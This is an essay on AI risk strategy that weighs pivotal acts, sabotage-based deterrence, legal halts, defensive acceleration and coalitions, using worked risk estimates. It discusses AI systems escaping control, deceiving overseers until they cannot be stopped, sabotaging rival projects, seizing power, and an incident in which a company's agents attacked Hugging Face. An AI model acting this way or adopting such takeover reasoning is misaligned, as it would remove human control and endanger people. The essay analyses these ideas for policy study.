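Governments have occasionally brought nearly every holdout into an agreement. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 restricts CFCs and other chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Only 24 countries signed it at first, but every country has since ratified it. The world has phased out about 99 percent of the chemicals it covers.

The Montreal Protocol required members to stop buying CFCs from countries outside the treaty, and later to stop selling to them. A country that stayed out lost most of its trading partners for these chemicals. China and India still hesitated, because switching would be expensive and rich countries had caused most of the damage. In 1990 the members set up a fund to pay poorer countries' costs, and both joined within two years. Chemical companies had meanwhile developed affordable substitutes.

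All of these measures have counterparts in AI. Governments could make access to markets and chips depend on alignment, as the treaty did with trade in CFCs, and could pay for alignment in poorer countries or at smaller companies. Alignment research can make the safe choice cheap, as the substitutes for CFCs did. The fund is perhaps the most useful precedent, because it brought in countries that saw little reason to bear the cost themselves.

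Someone cheated even though every country had joined the treaty. In 2018, Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported in Nature that emissions of one of the main CFCs had risen by about 13,000 tonnes a year since 2012, although countries were reporting almost no production. Scientists later traced much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese authorities cracked down, and by 2019 emissions had fallen again.

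The ozone layer could survive this because the extra emissions were about 4 percent of the chemical's peak. If they had continued, they would have delayed recovery rather than prevented it, so the treaty's members had several years to notice and stop the cheating. With AI, a single violation might do irreversible harm, and air samples don't reveal what a data centre is training. The treaty also never had to deal with a group like Aum Shinrikyo, because nobody wanted to destroy the ozone layer for its own sake.

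An agreement on AI could still remove a great deal of risk. Suppose that six developers in the earlier model refuse to pay and nine pay, and that norms and fines bring some of the six round:

| Developers that still refuse | Yearly risk | Ten-year risk |
|---|---|---|
| Six | 48% | 99.8% |
| One | 12% | 74% |
| None | 3% | 26% |

If five of the six holdouts adopt safety measures, the yearly risk falls by about three quarters, but a catastrophe within ten years is still more likely than not. The sixth will probably be the hardest to reach. Norms and fines work first on developers with customers, assets and a reputation to protect, so those that hold out longest are likely to be the best hidden or the most determined.

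## Using the first aligned system to stop everyone else

Suppose norms and fines work on every developer except one determined holdout. If defenders can't rely on beating the holdout's system, somebody has to stop the holdout before the system is ready. Yudkowsky gives this task, which he calls a pivotal act, to whoever builds the first aligned AGI. The need for it follows from his argument that one careless developer is enough to cause a catastrophe.

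### Why the act has to be large

The sixth point on Yudkowsky's 2022 list is that while only one or a few developers have AGI, they must use it to prevent anyone else from building an unaligned AGI that destroys the world. He calls this a pivotal act, and his usual example is "burn all GPUs", the chips that train most AI. He doesn't recommend this. A machine that hunted down every such chip would have to work in extremely complicated surroundings, which would make it needlessly hard to align. He uses the example because it would take only slightly more power than a pivotal act needs, and because he can discuss it without seeming to advocate it. He expects the acts that might work to remain politically unacceptable.

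Yudkowsky's seventh point is that no act is both weak enough to be safe and strong enough to work. People can't stop every other AGI project with the tools they have, because their opponents are about as capable as they are. They would need an AI that can work out things they can't, and such an AI would no longer be safe just because it is weak. Yudkowsky mocks the idea of improving public debate by letting GPT-4 argue about science on Twitter, which would do nothing about a careless laboratory six months behind. He compares a system strong enough for a pivotal act to a nuclear reactor core, which stays safe only while its safety features keep working.

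A pivotal act requires much more of alignment than Christiano's goal of keeping up with unaligned AI in ordinary work, where people can often notice a failure and fix it. The developer gets one try with a system that could kill everyone. As a standard for success, Yudkowsky would accept an AGI that could carry out the act with a less than 50 percent chance of killing more than a billion people.

### When acting first makes sense

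The case for a pivotal act depends on several beliefs at once. The first is that takeoff will be fast, so the first developer to reach AGI will briefly be much stronger than anyone else. The second is that, as Tyre expects, there is a cheap or quiet method of attack that defenders can't stop, so an aligned system can't protect people from an unaligned rival of equal strength. The third is that rivals will catch up within months or a couple of years, at least one of them won't pay for safety, and no government will stop it in time. Anyone who believes all this will want the first aligned developer to act while it still has the lead.

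The act still has to be less dangerous than waiting. Suppose an attempt has a 30 percent chance of causing a catastrophe itself, because the system turns out to be unaligned or because the attempt starts a war. It has a 40 percent chance of stopping every rival for good, and otherwise it fails and leaves the world as it was. If *R* is the risk of catastrophe from waiting, the risk from acting is

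$$0.3 + 0.3R,$$

which is lower than *R* only when *R* is above about 43 percent. The example of ten developers with a low alignment tax gives these ten-year risks:

| Chance that a dangerous deployment ends in catastrophe (*d*) | Risk from waiting | Risk from acting |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | over 99.9% | 60% |
| 0.2 | 71% | 51% |
| 0.02 | 11% | 33% |

Attempting a pivotal act triples the risk of catastrophe if defences are good, but if there are none, almost any attempt looks better than waiting, even one with a 90% chance of catastrophe. So people who disagree about pivotal acts may agree about how dangerous the act is and disagree about how bad things will be without it.

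### The harm done by the plan itself

In *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (Critch, 2022), AI safety researcher Andrew Critch criticizes the argument for a pivotal act, which he had heard from dozens of people. He agrees that AGI could cause human extinction, and that if other projects continue after the first safe AGI, one of them will probably build an unsafe one. But he doesn't think it follows that the first developer should use its AGI to destroy everyone else's hardware. In his view, a company will probably develop other startling abilities well before AGI, and can show them to influential outsiders who hadn't believed in the danger. Those outsiders can then help bring in regulation.

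Critch worries most about the years before the act. A company that plans to attack all its rivals has to hire people who can tolerate that plan, and other institutions won't want to work with them. As the company grows, its staff will suspect each other of disloyalty. Some will leave and tell competitors about the plan, and the competitors will fear for their property and even their physical safety. The competitors will race harder, because whoever gets AGI first decides what happens to the rest. If the company does win, it will feel pressure to act before anyone can stop it, just when it most needs time to check that its system is aligned.

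The race could add a lot of risk. In the same example, with a *d* of 0.2, suppose it raises each careful developer's yearly chance of a dangerous deployment from 1 to 5 percent. The risk of catastrophe over the three years before anyone can act then rises from 31 to 44 percent.

Critch thinks humanity should develop ways to destroy hardware in an emergency, such as devices that disable electronics with an electromagnetic pulse, in case an AGI escapes onto the internet or an irresponsible country builds one unsafely. But he objects to AI companies doing this. In a sequel, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022), he imagines an "AI immune system", made up of a much more secure internet and a network of pulse emitters that shut down any equipment that seems to be running a rogue AI. Many states and companies would each build a part, so none of them would be trying to change the whole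 world by itself.

Yudkowsky asked who would monitor every computer, and what they would do to countries that refused to be monitored. He wrote that he had said "burn all GPUs" "to be frank about these things being scary", and a plan can sound less frightening just because it is vague. Another reader compared the emitters to missiles, which the system might have to fire into China or Russia. The system would also have to be extraordinarily accurate. If it checked 10,000 data centres every day, with one false alarm per million checks, it would wreck three or four by mistake each year.

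John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, thought that Critch had listed the drawbacks of acting alone without comparing them with the alternative. He pointed to gain-of-function research, in which scientists make viruses more dangerous to study them. The world hasn't banned it, even though regulators have plenty of ideas for a ban and frightening demonstrations of what the research can do, everyone understands a plague, and nobody stands to earn a fortune from the work. Critch answered that Wentworth was ignoring the harm done by planning to act alone. Wentworth acknowledged this harm but still thought that aiming to act alone makes success more likely by "multiple orders of magnitude", even allowing for how rivals would react.

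Wentworth may well be right about the odds, but a ratio isn't enough to show whether acting alone is worth the damage from the race. A hundredfold advantage could mean a 10 percent chance of success against a 0.1 percent chance. That would lower the risk of catastrophe by at most about ten percentage points, less than the thirteen points the race had already added in the example. If acting alone had a 40 percent chance of success, it could easily be worth the damage. The comparison therefore needs an estimate of how likely the act is to work, and nobody has a good one.

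A commenter suggested a compromise: nobody should found a company to carry out a pivotal act, but a well-meaning developer that finds itself able to carry one out should do so. The commenter worried that the developer would act without being sure its AI was aligned, and asked whether there was any reason to expect developers to misjudge this in a particular direction. One reason is that the most confident developer is likely to act first, and it may be confident because it is mistaken. If five developers could act, and each independently had a 10 percent chance of wrongly believing its system aligned, there would be a 41 percent chance that at least one of them was wrong.

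### The power to stop rivals

In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano calls the idea of a pivotal act misguided. Many of the acts Yudkowsky discusses would give a company overwhelming military power, which it would use for something fairly limited, such as restricting powerful computers, but could also use to impose whatever world order it liked. States would be right to see this as a threat to their existence, and Christiano expects them to respond strongly. He thinks Yudkowsky greatly underestimates how hard it would be for an AI developer to take over the world in secret.

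A malicious developer who wanted to rule would also need to stop all rivals, and would probably describe the plan in the same words as a well-meaning one. Outsiders can't tell the two apart, and the well-meaning developer might change after winning. A government that tolerated such a project because its leaders seemed decent would be trusting them with unchecked power.

Christiano also questions why anyone would prefer this route to ordinary politics. Yudkowsky thinks that building a powerful enough system will almost certainly destroy the world, so the pivotal act has a tiny chance of success by his own estimate. Persuading governments to restrict powerful computers would be historically unusual, and Christiano agrees that such coordination has often failed even when the stakes were clear. But he gives it a much better chance than Yudkowsky gives survival. Preferring the pivotal act would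 require extreme confidence that politics will fail, and Christiano doubts that Yudkowsky knows enough about government to be that confident.

A commenter on Critch's essay saw the two routes as ends of a scale. At one end, a person who could build an aligned superintelligence in a basement would need no political support, while at the other, a leader who already ruled the world would need no superintelligence. Realistic plans fall in between, and those with less technical power need more political support.

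### The day after

Another critic asked what the company would do after melting every AI chip on Earth. Every government would regard it as an enemy and try to destroy it. Countries would then rebuild their chip factories and resume building AI, angrier and in more of a hurry. To prevent this, the company would need to defeat all the world's armies and then govern, or persuade governments to do as it says. The critic doubted that an AI able to do this safely would be much easier to build than one that people could trust with everything.

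A defender of the idea agreed that melting the chips once wouldn't count as a pivotal act, because it wouldn't prevent anything if people could build new ones. The defender suggested that the AI might instead persuade the public through propaganda, or release tiny machines that keep destroying chips and are very hard to get rid of. The critic expected people to find a kind of computer that the machines didn't recognise. Propaganda that could permanently stop every country from building AI would amount to governing those countries.

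Some proposed acts wouldn't attack anybody. One was to scan the brains of trustworthy researchers and run them as software, so that they could do a thousand years of thinking in a short time and perhaps find a better solution. The usual reply is that a company able to simulate people this fast would already have AI beyond human ability, and its dangers.

Another commenter argued that time and materials limit these plans more than intelligence does. Even a brilliant AI has to design new machinery, get people to build it and wait for the parts. During that time the company has to hide what it has, because the nearest government could seize it. The objection is weaker for plans that need only software. An AI could sabotage rival projects over the internet within weeks, but it would then have to keep watching for new ones.

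### If the first attack wins

A reader found a conflict in *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* that is also a dilemma about pivotal acts. If the first attack wins, a pivotal act is feasible. If a pivotal act isn't feasible, someone else can build a new AI to replace the attacker's, so no lone attacker can win for good.

Herd replies that an attack can be feasible and still bloody, so the answer depends on timing and the leader's character. Suppose that stopping all rivals would kill a thousand people while one developer has AGI, a million once five do, and 100 million once fifty do. A leader prepared to risk 10,000 lives would have to act at the start. After that, only people prepared to kill more could do it.

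Herd originally expected the first owners of AGI to hold back from a pivotal act. After the discussion, he thought they would probably attempt one, even if it was risky, because the danger of letting AGI spread seemed so obvious. But if everyone expects this, rivals have even more reason to race, as Critch fears. Herd hopes that a few governments will instead jointly impose a worldwide ban, and he wants them to share the benefits of their AGIs widely so that other countries accept it.

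### States that sabotage each other

Governments might also stop each other's projects without waiting for an aligned AGI. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, argue that any great power would try to stop a rival from building superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks. They oppose an American crash programme to build it first, because other countries would find out and retaliate. They also doubt that an agreed moratorium would hold when states can't check on each other.

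Hendrycks and colleagues propose deterrence, which they call "mutual assured AI malfunction" (MAIM). A state that rushed to build superintelligence would expect its rivals to sabotage the project. The rivals would start with spying and covert sabotage, then move to open cyberattacks, and would bomb data centres only as a last resort. Hendrycks and colleagues think something like this will happen anyway. They want to make it more predictable with an agreed order of escalation, inspections of data centres, and data centres built far from cities. They don't expect the standoff to last for decades.

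MAIM would turn Christiano's prediction about how states would respond into a policy. Any company or country preparing a pivotal act would be the kind of target it describes, however careful the developer. A superintelligence that faithfully obeys the United States might frighten China as much as one that obeys nobody, so accepting the alignment tax wouldn't protect an American project from sabotage.

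In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) of the RAND Corporation, an American policy institute, called such threats of sabotage "unilateral and coercive" and worried that a state with poor intelligence might attack too early. They also doubted that the threat would deter anyone. A country that stops its own programme loses much the same as it would lose to sabotage, so it may as well continue.

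Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, answered that threatening to sabotage a bid for total dominance is self-defence, because the bid itself is the coercive act. In their view, the risk of a mistaken attack comes from the race to superintelligence and would exist without MAIM. They also argued that the policy can help even if it doesn't stop a determined rival, because the rival would be slowed by having to spend money protecting its data centres and would reveal its intentions by ignoring repeated warnings.

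Other critics asked what would trigger an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest fully automated AI research, in which a huge number of AIs design their successors without human help. David Abecassis objected that this process might take only days or weeks to produce superintelligence, leaving no time to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections put it at months to years. They also argue that a threat can work without a precise limit, since no country has tested how destructive a cyberattack must be before the United States retaliates with nuclear weapons. Their argument is less reassuring if the process takes only weeks, because a state that has never seen automated research may need most of that time to recognise it.

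In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney estimates in three steps how likely it is that China would sabotage American AI and the United States, as the leader, would back down. He gives a 70 percent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence. If so, he thinks it 60 percent likely that China would delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage. If that happened, he thinks it 60 percent likely that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying these gives about a 25 percent chance that all three happen.

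Delaney also shows that the resulting policies would be strange. Someone who wants MAIM to work should deliberately leave data centres short of the highest level of cybersecurity, so that rivals can see inside them and sabotage them without using missiles. But a data centre open to Chinese spies may also be open to thieves who would use the model themselves or sell it to a developer that will not pay for safety. Someone who would rather the United States won the race should instead strengthen the data centres and threaten severe retaliation.

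*Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that AI may help protect projects from hackers and saboteurs, whether or not anyone wants them to be more secure. States could then threaten each other only with missiles, and a small misjudgement could start a war. MIRI's governance researchers are somewhat more hopeful in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025). They consider a regime in which states threaten to sabotage each other's projects a possible default, and note that states can deliberately make their own projects easier to see and disrupt.

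Two of the RAND critics have since described less threatening alternatives. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr proposes that the United States and China restrain themselves, reassure each other and become more resilient, so that neither feels it has to attack first. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) also emphasise resilience, drawing on the developments that steadied the Cold War nuclear rivalry. Resilience gives a country less reason to start a war over a rival's lead, because it can survive that lead.

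MAIM does little to stop small developers that neglect safety, whatever its effect on great powers. A cult has no national territory to lose, and spies would struggle to detect a project that fits into an ordinary building. The threat works best against projects with billions of dollars' worth of hardware, and efficient training is letting some dangerous projects use less.

### A halt enforced by law

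Yudkowsky's organisation, MIRI, now campaigns for governments to stop the development of superintelligence. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (April 2026), Yudkowsky argues for a law that would confine the specialised chips used to train and run large AIs to a limited number of data centres, which would operate only under international supervision. The law would stop AI from becoming more capable well short of superintelligence, since nobody knows how close to it is safe.

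Unlike the pivotal act of 2022, a halt doesn't require anyone to build an aligned AGI first. Governments could enforce it with the police and weapons they already have, so they wouldn't have to gamble on a system that might be unaligned. But it requires the cooperation between states that Yudkowsky had thought hopeless, and Wentworth's point about gain-of-function research counts against it as much as against Critch. Yudkowsky is a little more encouraged by politicians than he used to be. He told the people behind a proposed American ban on new data centres that a superintelligence abroad could kill Americans just as easily, and they later added restrictions on chip exports.

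Yudkowsky insists that a partial halt is useless. If only Iceland allowed such data centres, a superintelligence built there could still kill everyone. If a government ruined one company, others would buy the chips it would have bought, and if the head of Google DeepMind tried to close it, Google would replace him. In his view, closing down 5 percent of AI research would save no one and would only slightly delay everyone's death. This is an extreme version of the claim that one developer is enough to cause a catastrophe, and it leaves no role for a low alignment tax. Yudkowsky thinks some Anthropic employees are noticeably better than the rest of the industry, but according to The Decoder he wants the law to treat all AI companies the same.

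Critics have suggested that beliefs like these justify violence against AI companies. Yudkowsky rejects this on moral grounds, and also because attacking one executive or building wouldn't stop the others and would turn the public against the cause. He wants force that people can predict and avoid, as they avoid prison by paying their taxes. A company's surprise attack on everyone else's chips would fail this standard. A commenter objected that states don't always follow their own rules, so force isn't predictable just because a government uses it.

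Yudkowsky says enforcement might involve military force, even against a nuclear power. If North Korea stole chips and built a secret data centre, he thinks the United States and China should tell it to shut the data centre down and, if diplomacy failed, destroy the data centre with conventional weapons. He doesn't think North Korea would respond with a nuclear attack, because its leaders want to survive. He wants the great powers to say this plainly in advance, since wars have started when one side misjudged what the other would fight over.

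Some people say that only a world dictatorship could enforce such a ban, and he answers that some people said the same about nuclear weapons in the 1940s and 1950s. The United States and the Soviet Union hated each other, but they cooperated to stop those weapons from spreading, and they did it without ruling the world. Most people would hardly notice a law against smuggling billions of dollars' worth of chips to build a superintelligence.

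The precedent is encouraging about cooperation and less so about results. Nine states have nuclear weapons, which most people would count as a partial success. By Yudkowsky's own reasoning, a ban on superintelligence that failed nine times would have failed completely. Inspectors would also have to look for ever smaller groups of chips as training became more efficient. Suppose that a dangerous AI would take 29,000 H100s today, and that inspectors can find any group of more than 100. If algorithms kept improving sixfold a year, a developer could hide the project after

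$$\frac{\ln(29{,}000/100)}{\ln 6} \approx 3.2 \text{ years}.$$

If the halt also slowed research enough that algorithms improved by only 50% a year, it could last about 14 years. But research on algorithms needs far less equipment than a large training run, and inspectors would find it much harder to detect.

The halt would also leave existing AI in place. Yudkowsky himself argues that Claude Mythos could have taken down the American power grid if someone had misused it or it had escaped control. Governments could supervise the company's copies, but they couldn't recall the open-weight models already on people's computers. Hospitals and electricity companies would still have to defend themselves against attackers using those models.

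## Defending gradually, without one decisive act

Hospitals, electricity companies, governments, DNA suppliers and AI developers can all improve their defences without waiting for a treaty or a superhuman AI. The more optimistic writers on AI risk recommend taking many such measures at once, hoping that together they will give enough protection even if none would alone.

### Racing through a minefield

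In 2022 Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, compared AI development to a race through a minefield in which a single mine can endanger every runner. A cautious developer may set off a mine if it goes too fast, but if it goes too slowly, a less cautious developer may get ahead and set one off. Karnofsky hopes that cautious developers and governments will together always be strong enough to contain the incautious ones. He wants cautious developers to keep building AI, because otherwise the incautious would have the most powerful systems.

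He doesn't expect easy alignment to be enough. Even if a safe system took only about 10 percent more effort than a dangerous one, he would still worry about how many developers might skip that extra effort.

Karnofsky puts alignment research first on his list because it gives cautious developers systems they can trust to help contain the others. He thinks building such systems takes more than making a product safe enough to sell. If training punishes only the bad behaviour that people notice, a system may learn to behave well until people can no longer stop it.

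Threat assessment means measuring how dangerous systems are and showing others the results. It is aimed at careless developers. For example, researchers might train a system to deceive people in order to prove that this can happen. Avoiding races helps developers that would be careful if they had no competition. Two companies that would both rather go slowly could share safety work or even merge, if competition law allowed it.

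To deal with developers that nobody can persuade, Karnofsky wants governments to look for dangerous projects around the world, much as the United States looks for signs of secret nuclear weapons programmes. He imagines this starting with voluntary promises that later become law. He also wants aligned systems in wide use, where they can fix software flaws and compete with unaligned systems for money and allies. He thinks developers should release such systems only when a catastrophe is unlikely, but should then do so quickly. He admits that each developer will be tempted to think its own systems safer than everyone else's.

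### What to share and what to keep secret

Karnofsky would spread safety techniques and evidence of danger widely, while guarding the parameters of the best models and some of the knowledge needed to build them. But the same information is often worth both sharing and guarding. A demonstration that a model can design a weapon warns careless developers but also shows ambitious ones what they could have. Publishing an alignment method that makes agents more reliable also helps malicious developers.

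How much this matters depends on how many other developers still need the method. In the example of ten developers with a *d* of 0.2, suppose that only one in ten of the non-payer's dangerous deployments ends in catastrophe, because its system is so unreliable. Suppose also that publishing a new alignment method raises this to one in five. If alignment is still expensive for the other nine and the new method makes it cheap, publishing cuts the yearly risk from 46 to 12 percent. But if the nine already have good methods and the new one only halves their small chance of an accident, publishing raises the yearly risk from 7 to 11 percent.

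Sharing is therefore a much better idea while most developers lack a good method. It is also safer to share techniques that add little to a system's usefulness, such as ways to detect deception.

### Defensive acceleration

Karnofsky's plan works only while cautious developers stay ahead. In *d/acc*, Vitalik Buterin (2025), co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, looks for defences that don't depend on who is ahead. The name stands for "decentralised and democratic, differential defensive acceleration". Buterin wants people to develop protective technologies faster than destructive ones, without giving more power to a central authority.

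He argues for each part of the idea by describing what would happen without it. If people spread technology widely but neglect defence, they face a constant risk of catastrophe, or of a protector who takes power and never gives it up. If they leave defence to a central authority, that authority may itself be the danger. He thinks, for instance, that government-funded experiments on viruses may have caused the COVID-19 pandemic. If they try to slow technology down, whoever cheats most gets ahead.

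In his main example, a dangerous virus appears in 2042. Most buildings already filter their air, and pocket testers tell people when to put on a mask. About 60 percent of people follow the advice, and the outbreak is over in two months.

Suppose, as an invented example, that each infected person would normally infect three others, and filters halve this to 1.5. If 60 percent of people then wear masks that cut the infections they pass on by 60 percent, the average falls to 0.96 and the outbreak shrinks. Without the filters, the average would be 1.92, and cases would nearly double with each round of infection. The filters work even if no one knows who released the virus or why.

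The objection Buterin found most compelling was that there may be too little time. Critics told him that AGI might be three years away and superintelligence another three, so somebody must also slow down the dangerous work. He suggests starting with liability for the people who use, supply or develop a harmful AI, and for the owners of any equipment it hacks while causing a catastrophe. Holding owners liable would give everyone a reason to secure their computers and laboratories.

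If liability proved too weak, he would add an emergency brake: industrial AI chips would stop working unless three international bodies all signed a permit each week. Nobody could issue a permit for one machine without issuing it for all of them, so governments would struggle to exempt their armies. He would aim to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two.

Better algorithms would gradually offset this limit on computing power. If their efficiency grew sixfold each year, they would cancel even a 99 percent cut after 31 months, although research would probably slow down with so few chips. Buterin considers both measures stopgaps because he expects that in five years a laptop will be able to do what takes a supercomputer today.

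### How societies adapt

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) looks beyond control of developers for similar reasons. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained models using more computing power than was used to train GPT-3, a language model from 2020. As training keeps getting cheaper, a government that tried to control everyone training models above a fixed level of ability would eventually have to inspect private citizens.

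Bernardi and colleagues therefore want societies to reduce the harm that an AI capability causes after it has spread, just as countries adapt to climate change while cutting emissions. They divide the work into avoidance, defence and remedy. For a terrorist attack on the power grid, avoidance might mean an agreement to prosecute attackers wherever they live. Defence might mean using AI to find and fix flaws in the grid's software. Remedies include backup power for hospitals and regular practice at restarting the grid.

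Several imperfect stages can together give strong protection. In the earlier example, keeping the ten-year risk below 1 percent meant stopping all but about one in 600 dangerous deployments. If avoidance, defence and remedy worked independently, each would need to stop only 88 percent of what reached it. But nobody can remedy an attack that kills everyone, so against such an attack avoidance and defence would each have to stop 96 percent.

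Bernardi and colleagues propose a repeating cycle for finding the right measures, in which a society forecasts the risks, chooses responses, carries them out and measures the results. They acknowledge that this can be slow. Measures against smoking took decades even after people understood the harm. AI changes much faster, and some of the damage may be irreversible, in which case the society cannot try again.

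### An "AI defense system"

An alignment researcher who reviewed Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky suggested talking about an "AI defense system" instead of a "pivotal act", a term the researcher thought carried too many assumptions and led to unproductive political arguments. A defense system could take many forms, and many institutions could build it. The researcher still believed that it would need an aligned AI capable enough to defend against unaligned ones, and thought a fairly fast takeoff was plausible.

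Another critic of pivotal acts compared the problem to nuclear safety. Armed police could have prevented the Chernobyl disaster by storming the control room, but power stations are safe mainly because engineers add many layers of protection. A defender of the term replied that a collection of helpful measures may never end the danger, and that vague plans tend to make people more hopeful than they should be.

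That is a fair demand, and gradual defence can meet it if it improves fast enough. In the example of ten developers with a low tax, suppose *d* starts at 0.2 and halves every year. The risk of catastrophe over all future years is about 22 percent, because the later years add almost nothing. The total rises to 44 percent if *d* halves only every three years, and to 46 percent if *d* halves every year but the improvement starts three years late.

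### Programmes in 2025 and 2026

The clearest results so far come from software. DARPA, the American military's research agency, says it offered more than $29 million in prizes in a competition for AI systems that find and fix software flaws by themselves. For the final in August 2025, the organisers hid 70 flaws in 54 million lines of code. DARPA reports that the teams' systems found 54 of these and patched 43, and that they also found 18 real flaws the organisers had not planted, of which they patched 11.

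Each task cost about $152 on average. ARPA-H's *Challenge showcases AI's power to secure America's health care* compares this with the hundreds to hundreds of thousands of dollars that companies pay outsiders for reporting a flaw. DARPA then offered the finalists another $1.4 million for work on important real software, and by March 2026 they had found 83 vulnerabilities, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

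Flaws in real software are fixed much more slowly than those in DARPA's final, where the systems patched 80 percent of the planted flaws they found. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087 flaws to 680 open-source projects and knew of 629 fixes, or about 12 percent. The comparison is a little unfair, since some of Anthropic's reports were presumably recent and maintainers of real software have to check every change. In June, Bruce Schneier (2026) complained in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* that almost none of the flaws had been patched, and that Anthropic wanted people to trust its figures without seeing the details. An attacker with a similar model can find the same flaws, so paying people to fix them may now do more good than paying to find more.

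In the largest recent pledge, *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*, OpenAI promises 1 billion dollars in subsidised access to its cyber models, training and technical support. Mitchell (2026), in *OpenAI launches Daybreak for frontline defenders*, reports that OpenAI intends to spend this within six months on organisations such as water companies, local governments, small banks and open-source projects. About 2,000 organisations were already using the tools. Part of the billion is a discount on OpenAI's own products, so the pledge will probably cost the company less than that. The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny* (2026) reports the pledge alongside the Hugging Face attack, which OpenAI's own agents carried out.

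OpenAI's nonprofit foundation also pays for defence. In *Resilience in the age of AI*, Wojciech Zaremba recalls that OpenAI's early team expected AI's benefits to depend mainly on solving alignment. He now calls alignment "only one part of the puzzle". The foundation was finalising more than $130 million in grants for protection against engineered diseases and cyberattacks, for model safety, and for research on how AI affects young people. In biology, it favours measures that work against any germ, such as cleaner indoor air. OpenAI expects the foundation to invest at least $1 billion in a year, but that includes medical research and other programmes.

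OpenAI's announcement *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* (May 2026) also uses the phrase "defensive acceleration", for a programme that gives vetted developers and American government partners access to a biology model. The programme may well help defenders, but it lets a company decide who counts as a defender, which fits poorly with the decentralised half of Buterin's idea.

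### Who pays and who watches

A defence that protects everyone is hard to sell because each buyer gets only a small share of the benefit. Suppose a defence costs 1 billion dollars and lowers the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point. In the "dangerous valley" example, a catastrophe would cost the company 20 billion dollars and society 10 trillion. The defence is worth 200 million dollars to the company and 100 billion to society, so the company won't buy it for its own protection.

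Taxes are the usual way to fund defensive technology, but governments would have to spend the money before most voters had seen any danger. Buterin distrusts central planning and would rather find fairer ways for large groups to choose what to fund. But people judge large totals badly. In one study, they offered about 80 dollars to save 2,000 birds and about the same to save 200,000. So Buterin would ask jurors which of two projects contributed more to a result, and use competing AI models to predict their answers for pairs that no juror had judged. A critic doubted that approval from like-minded people could keep developers building only defensive technology for generations, because incentives tend to shape culture.

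His proposal to make the owners of hacked equipment liable also has a problem, because the owners with the weakest defences often have the least money. Even the threat of ruin won't get a small water company to buy security it can't afford, so the company would need a subsidy as well.

Defenders also want to detect attacks early, and large data centres and DNA suppliers give inspectors obvious places to look. A cult with ten chips and its own laboratory equipment might avoid both. To find it, a government might have to watch ordinary people. Bostrom has imagined a "freedom tag" that everyone wears and that uploads video and sound for machines to check. Buterin rejects this kind of control and believes that compulsory pandemic measures caused a political backlash that could last for decades. But a society that refuses such surveillance has to accept that some attacks will come without warning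 and spend more on protection that is already in place when they happen.

### A small coalition

Seth Herd doubts that defences can hold forever as more people acquire powerful systems, so he wants a few governments to ban further AGI projects and share the benefits of their own.

The coalition would use the time to work out how to give an AI good values. It would then hand control to such an AI before a ruthless leader could take over the obedient AIs. Many people would object to this, because nobody could overrule the new AI if its values turned out to be wrong.

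A commenter was more hopeful about cooperation because every leader would have superhuman advice. Their AIs would warn them if a contest for total power was likely to end in disaster. These warnings should help leaders who want to avoid disaster, but a leader who wants to rule may decide to take the risk.

Sharing the benefits could work like the ozone treaty's fund. The coalition would have to form early, because the risk of a breach grows with the number of AGI owners. If each owner has a 2 percent chance each year of breaking the agreement, the yearly chance that at least one does so is about 10 percent with five owners and 64 percent with fifty. The coalition's members would hold the kind of power that Christiano fears in a pivotal act, so the plan depends heavily on whether they could restrain each other. They would also need to find secret projects. Herd mentions a surveillance system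 that would use encryption to protect privacy, but he doesn't know whether anyone could build it.

### What would count against each view

A government could fund several of these strategies at once, but they rest on different assumptions, and new evidence should shift money between them.

| View | Attackers | Takeoff | Non-payers | What to fund first | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
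| Worldwide halt | One unaligned superintelligence defeats any defence | May come without warning | One is enough | Inspection of chips and data centres under a treaty | Aligned systems repeatedly contain equally capable hostile ones in realistic tests |
| Pivotal act | Attack beats defence | Fast, with one developer briefly far ahead | Catch up within months or a few years | Very reliable alignment at the leading developer | Several developers stay level while AI automates research |
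| Deterrence by sabotage | Rival states, which can see each other's projects | Lasts long enough for states to react | Mostly large projects | Intelligence and inspections | A small, hidden project builds a dangerous system |
| Chip control | Need many chips | Slow enough for a delay to help | Can't easily buy or make chips | A chip registry and checks on cloud customers | Small training runs or distilled models reach dangerous levels |
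| Norms and law | Mostly negligent companies | Slow enough for regulators | Have customers and assets to lose | Independent auditors and shared tests | Companies treat fines as a running cost, or the worst incidents come from groups outside the law's reach |
| Defence by the majority | Have only a limited advantage | Gradual | Start with few resources | Cheap alignment and defensive uses of AI | A much weaker attacker defeats well-prepared defenders |
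| Karnofsky's plan | The cautious can contain them while ahead | Leaves time to test and warn | Some will listen, and governments must watch the rest | Alignment and demonstrations of danger | Careless developers ignore clear demonstrations |
| Defensive acceleration and adaptation | Good defences stop most attacks | Leaves years to prepare | Will always exist | Clean air, secure software and backups | Fixes and filters keep arriving after the attacks |
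| Herd's coalition | The most ruthless eventually wins | Slow enough for owners to multiply | Keep growing in number | Talks between governments likely to have AGI first | Many owners of powerful systems coexist for years without an attack |
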